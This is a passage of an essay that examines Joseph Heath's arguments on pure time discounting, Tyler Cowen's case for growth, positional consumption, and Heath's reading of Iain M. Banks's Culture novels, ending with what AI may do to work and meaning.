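Those who want δ to be zero start from the premise that the date at which someone suffers is no reason to care less about their suffering. Mogensen points out in *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?* that this isn't just a utilitarian view. Rawls and the political philosopher Simon Caney, who both reject utilitarianism, accept it too.

Their best reply to Heath is that a constant δ favors earlier dates, while the partiality he defends favors actual, living people. Suppose a girl born today suffers through a heat wave when she is 80. At 1.5% a year, her suffering counts for about 30% of the same suffering now, even though she is already alive. The weight also keeps falling after everyone now living has died. Saving 1,000 people a century from now ranks above saving 4,000 people two centuries from now, though nearly all of them are strangers who haven't been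 born. If the aim is to favor the living, it would make more sense to give them full weight and everyone born later a single lower weight.

Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* gives Heath some support here. Mogensen considers whether we may favor nearer generations as we favor closer relatives, which would explain why the weight keeps falling. He answers objections from the philosopher Derek Parfit, identifies several other limits of the idea, and argues that these limits mostly disappear when the global community decides together. Even so, kinship doesn't obviously support a rate as high as 1.5%. A parent who followed that rate would care over a third less about what happens to their child in 30 years than about what happens to the child today.

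Another defense relies on uncertainty. Minz Woo (2013), in *Discounting for Epistemic Reasons*, argues that it is rational to discount the well-being of later generations because society may change radically before they are born. This seems reasonable, but it discounts well-being only because our forecasts of it may be wrong, so it isn't pure time preference. The right discount rate then depends on how likely such radical changes are.

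Defenders of a zero δ still have to say how much people today must give up for the future. They can weigh all well-being equally, set a limit on the sacrifice that morality demands, and then do as much good as possible within it. This avoids the strange rankings that a positive δ produces, without requiring people today to impoverish themselves. But weighing everyone equally doesn't determine where the limit should be, so they need another argument for it. Heath can at least give a finance ministry a number, though his arguments don't show why it should be 1.5% instead of 0.5% or 3%.

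### Growth and *Stubborn Attachments*

Heath also disagreed with the economist Tyler Cowen, who values economic growth as much as Heath does. Hanson (2018), in a review also titled *Stubborn Attachments*, summarizes the main claims of Cowen's 2018 book of that name. They are that we should care much more about people in the distant future, and that promoting long-run growth is a robust way to do so.

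Cowen uses compound interest to argue against discounting future well-being. The Economist repeats his calculation that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today is worth 132 lives a century from now (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist covers Stubborn Attachments*, 2018). A review from the Cato Institute extends the calculation to 500 years and gets more than 39 billion lives. But in Cato Unbound (2019), Cowen wrote that the discount rate on future well-being doesn't have to be exactly zero, and that companies may discount money as they always have.

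The numbers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because much of an ordinary discount rate comes from growth. That people will be richer is no reason to value their lives less, so only δ applies to lives. The table shows how many future lives count as much as one life today.

| Yearly rate applied to lives | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 4.4 | about 1,700 | about 2.9 million |
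| 5% | 132 | about 39 billion | about 1.5 × 10²¹ |

The lower rate is far less dramatic, but 1,700 lives for one is still very hard to defend.

Frank describes Heath's review of the book as a rebuttal that covers threats to growth, positional goods and discounting, but doesn't lay out its arguments. Heath's other posts suggest how the argument about positional goods might go. If competitive consumption absorbs much of the extra income in rich countries, growth there will do less for our descendants than Cowen expects. In the carbon tax post, Heath concedes that growth saves lives in poor countries but says it doesn't make much difference in developed ones. He and Cowen therefore have little to disagree about on growth in Bangladesh. For rich countries, Cowen could reply that a new vaccine isn't a positional good, and that growth helps to pay for it.

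### Discounting and extinction

Discounting also weakens the longtermist case for preventing extinction, because most of the lives at stake would come far in the future. Heath doesn't discuss extinction in the carbon tax post, but the effect of a positive δ is easy to calculate. If the world's population and well-being stayed as they are for a million years, that future would be worth a million years of present well-being with δ at zero, but only about 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015) with δ at 1.5%.

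A project that lowers the risk of extinction this year by one in a million is worth a full year of the whole world's well-being if δ is zero, but only about 35 minutes of it if δ is 1.5%. The lower figure is not a decisive defeat for the longtermist, because 35 minutes for each of eight billion people adds up to more than 500,000 years of life.

A positive δ therefore weakens the case for some longtermist projects much more than for others. It makes a benefit that arrives only after a thousand years almost worthless. But extinction this century would kill people who are alive now, along with their children, and no plausible δ makes that a small loss. An effective altruist who works on preventing pandemics could accept Heath's discount rate and continue that work.

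## What AI and abundance do to work, status and culture

Heath expects future people to be much richer than we are, but he doubts that more wealth does much for people who already have plenty. In his posts on consumption, he argues that they spend the extra money competing with one another. In an essay about a fictional society where artificial intelligence does the necessary work, he worries that people would have nothing left to do that matters. He makes no forecast in that essay about real jobs or wages.

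### Twice the income, the same rank

Competition for positional goods, such as the enormous houses of Brampton, could absorb a rise in income. Suppose three families earn $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000, and each spends 40% of its income on housing. Then all three incomes double, and each family still spends 40% on housing, but on a house that costs twice as much to build. The middle family's housing bill rises from $40,000 to $80,000, and it still has the second-largest house. If only rank matters, the extra $40,000 has bought it nothing. The other $60,000 of its raise does make it better off, unless families also compete over goods like cars and holidays.

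Rank is rarely all that matters, though. A spare bedroom is useful when the grandparents visit, whatever size of house the neighbors have. When families bid for a fixed number of houses near a good school, the sellers gain as much as the buyers lose. Heath's complaint about waste is much more convincing when builders put up larger houses, because they use timber and labor that could have gone into something else. He prefers public spending to tax cuts because he thinks public goods don't set off the same competition.

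Heath does not apply this argument to AI in his essay on the fictional society. He accepts the premise that technology has ended scarcity there, and he never mentions positional goods.

### Why the Culture wins

The society is the Culture, a spacefaring civilization of humanlike people and intelligent machines in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. In *On Iain M. Banks*, Heath recalls that he decided to write about the novels when Banks announced that he had inoperable cancer. He wrote the piece quickly but had trouble publishing it. Sci Phi Journal ran the first half in November 2017, with the second due the following year. Elon Musk recommended the essay on Twitter in October 2023 as "worth reading".

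In *Why the Culture Wins*, Heath praises Banks for asking how technology would change society. By contrast, he thinks the feudal lords with energy weapons in Frank Herbert's *Dune* make no sense, because a feudal society couldn't produce such weapons and they would soon destroy feudalism. In Banks's Culture, a machine called a "slap drone" follows anyone who has committed a serious crime and stops them from committing another, so the society needs no criminal justice system.

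The main argument begins with the function of culture. Every society has to overcome collective action problems to get people to produce food, defend one another and educate children. Institutions organize this cooperation, and they work better when people's values fit them. For instance, a society under constant military threat will admire martial virtues, and a factory economy prizes punctuality. Strong family ties make it difficult to build a bureaucracy, because officials favor their relatives.

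In the past, cultures that supported effective institutions tended to win because their societies became richer or stronger, and others copied them or had to submit to them, as happened with Rome and Han China. But over the last century, nearly every country has accepted a market economy and a bureaucratic state. Heath thinks people often mislabel this as Westernization, since Western cultures have had to adapt to the same institutions. He sees little difference now in how well American, Japanese and European culture support a successful society, so they are left to compete on their ability to spread.

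Heath borrows the idea of a "meme" from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who coined the term for a unit of culture that people copy from one another. Some memes spread because they are useful, like cooking with fire, and others because they get people to pass them on, like chain letters. Heath puts Confucianism mostly in the useful category because it helped to build a very stable state. He thinks Christianity has been less effective at producing stable states but much better at producing missionaries.

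Some invented growth rates show why it matters that institutions have converged. Suppose culture A gains 3% more followers a year through its strong institutions and none through persuasion, while culture B gains 1% through each. A grows faster, at 3% against 2%. If B then adopts A's institutions, it gains 3% from them and keeps its 1% from persuasion, so it grows at 4% while A still grows at 3%. B overtakes A's growth rate without becoming more persuasive, because its institutions are now as strong as A's. If the two have equal numbers of followers when B makes the change, B will have about 2.6 times as many as A after a century.

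In Heath's reading, Banks imagines this process continuing for another three or four hundred years. By then, technology has solved the problems that institutions used to solve, so a culture no longer needs to be useful. The culture that wins is the one that spreads most easily among humanlike beings. The Culture offers them lives as long as they like, constant parties and glands that produce drugs on demand.

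### Has culture lost its function?

Heath's recent work gives a reason to doubt that culture has lost its function. In *Reproducing civilization*, a Substack essay from October, Heath (2026) argues that liberal states and market economies rest on ideas that philosophers worked out before anyone put them into practice. These ideas are not intuitive, so teachers have to explain them to each generation, and the institutions would be in trouble if people generally lost faith in them. In 2017 he wrote that modern institutions solve many problems of social integration "in an almost mechanical way". Both claims can be true if rich countries all teach the ideas well enough, but then a country that stopped teaching them would fall behind, so culture would still have a function.

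The two essays are also in some tension over what people find attractive. In the later one, Heath writes that most people's ideals are a close community with shared values and a socialist economy. He thinks liberalism and capitalism are the best we can get for the foreseeable future, but that they disappoint people. In both essays he quotes Potter, his co-author on *The Rebel Sell*, on the idea that history ends in "little more than the admixture of the Bill of Rights and Best Buy". That doesn't sound like a contagious message. People may want the freedom and comfort of a liberal society without being persuaded by its principles, which is roughly how Banks's characters talk about the Culture.

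The Culture can avoid much of the disappointment because it has no money and everybody lives well. A blogger responded to the essay in a 2017 post, also titled *Why the Culture Wins*. He saw the Culture as the culmination of neoliberalism, by which he meant hedonistic individualism, rather than the utopian communism that Banks intended. That description fits how its people live, but it hardly fits an economy without money.

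The war in Banks's *Consider Phlebas* raises another difficulty for Heath's prediction. The Culture's enemies, the Idirans, have a hierarchical religious empire and assume that the decadent Culture will quickly give up. Heath attributes their mistake to the Culture's hidden sense of mission. But in a passage he quotes from the novel, the Culture spends the first phase of the war retreating while it switches its industry to war production and builds a fleet. Without those ships, the Culture might well have lost, even though its way of life was the most appealing in the galaxy. Machines now do what human institutions used to do, but those functions still matter in this war. Heath's prediction would fail if one side's machines were much better than the other's, because the less appealing culture could then win by force.

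### What the Minds do

The Culture's most powerful machines, AIs called Minds, make all the important decisions. *A Political History of the Future* (2018) notes that this is an odd government for an almost perfectly free society. Heath argues that the main effect of the Minds is to leave people with very little to do. He quotes Max Weber's line about modernity producing "specialists without spirit, sensualists without heart" and observes that AIs have taken over the specialists' role.

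The Minds also influence what the Culture spreads. Its Contact section interferes in less advanced societies to help the side that shares the Culture's values. Its opponents include "carbon fascists", who believe that only human experience has value in itself. Heath says every society with advanced technology must eventually decide whether AIs are persons, and a society governed by machines naturally favors the side that says they are. Contact's agents think they are helping the good guys, but to an outsider they are turning every society they meet into a copy of their own. Heath compares them to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who forcibly assimilate other species, but says Banks tricks his readers into sympathizing with the Culture.

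Heath takes the benevolence of the Minds from Banks and doesn't ask what would keep them benevolent. In a discussion under *On Iain M. Banks* that Heath didn't join, a commenter asked why those in power would keep useless people in such comfort. The commenter also thought Heath had missed a more immediate danger, that machines would put people out of work and make wealth far more unequal. Another reader replied that the rich couldn't defend their property if most people had no lawful access to resources. That has been a reasonable expectation when the rich needed other people as workers and guards, but it is less reassuring if machines can do both jobs.

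### Work, hobbies and meaning

Heath believes most people get their main sense of meaning and achievement from work. If work disappears, everything becomes a hobby. Hobbies are fun, but he thinks they can't give life meaning because they are optional, and if you stopped, "it would make no difference".

He thinks unlimited choice makes the problem worse. In traditional societies, family, sex and social station largely determined who a person was. Modern people define themselves by what they choose, such as a career or a spouse, but their talents and country of birth still limit their options. In the Culture, people can change sex, alter their brain chemistry and learn any skill, so they have nothing fixed to base a choice on. Heath agrees with his old teacher Charles Taylor that people need "strong evaluation", a sense that some ways of living are worthier than others and not just more enjoyable.

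Heath sees people responding to this in two main ways today. Some return to tradition, like the suburban American who rediscovers his Celtic heritage and names his child Cahal. Others make freedom their cause and want to bring it to everyone. The Culture does the second through Contact, and this completes Heath's explanation of why it wins, because its people need to convert others to feel useful, and so the emptiness of their lives helps their culture spread.

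The claim about hobbies is too strong. If a choir's only bass quits, the other singers will notice. Friendships are optional too, and few people think that makes them frivolous. An activity's importance seems to depend on whether other people need or want it. The philosopher Harvey Lederman comes close to this view in Life & Letters (2026), describing work that meets others' significant needs and wants as good in itself, whether the worker is a nurse or a banker. He fears that such work could disappear. But if service is what matters, someone who visits lonely neighbors for free provides a good deal of it, and for it to disappear, machines would have to replace people's company as well as their labor.

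A paid job doesn't guarantee meaning either. In *Reproducing civilization*, Heath defends the makers of Hellmann's mayonnaise against an investor who ridiculed them for saying their purpose was to reduce food waste. He thinks this purpose motivates employees better than making money for Unilever, the parent company. The university pays him to teach philosophy, but he prefers to think that he is "reproducing the foundations of Western civilization, one lecture at a time". If people with jobs have to look for a further purpose, losing a job may take away less meaning than Heath suggested in 2017, although a job does at least give them something to attach the purpose to.

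By contrast, Cowen predicts in his talk *Human life in a post-AGI world* that people living through the arrival of powerful AI will have more meaning than they can easily handle, because the stakes will be so high. He and Heath could both be right, since Cowen is talking about people alive now and Heath is describing a society long after the transition. Johnston, in *A coming age of leisure is a dangerous myth*, doubts that the free time will come. He argues that forces other than work and profit must shape true leisure, and that technology companies rely on fine-grained control.

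### Will the work disappear?

Heath adopts Banks's premise that work is no longer necessary without arguing for it. In *What will remain for people to do*, the economist Daniel Susskind concludes that some paid work would remain even if machines were more productive than people at every economically useful task.

One reason economists give is comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports an hour or look after 10 patients, while a person can write one report or look after one patient. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 10 reports for each patient it looks after, while the person gives up only one. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the patients to the person. The person's pay may still be very low. If machine time costs $5 an hour, the machine can look after a patient for 50 cents, and no employer will pay the person more than 50 cents an hour unless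 patients prefer human care. Susskind (2026) also takes seriously the possibility that there won't be enough work for everyone, though he doesn't think it inevitable.

The evidence from 2026 shows much smaller changes, mostly among the young. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. One explanation, in *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, is that AI replaces what people learn from classes and textbooks more easily than the judgment they build over years of work. The writer expects experience to protect fewer workers as AI improves.
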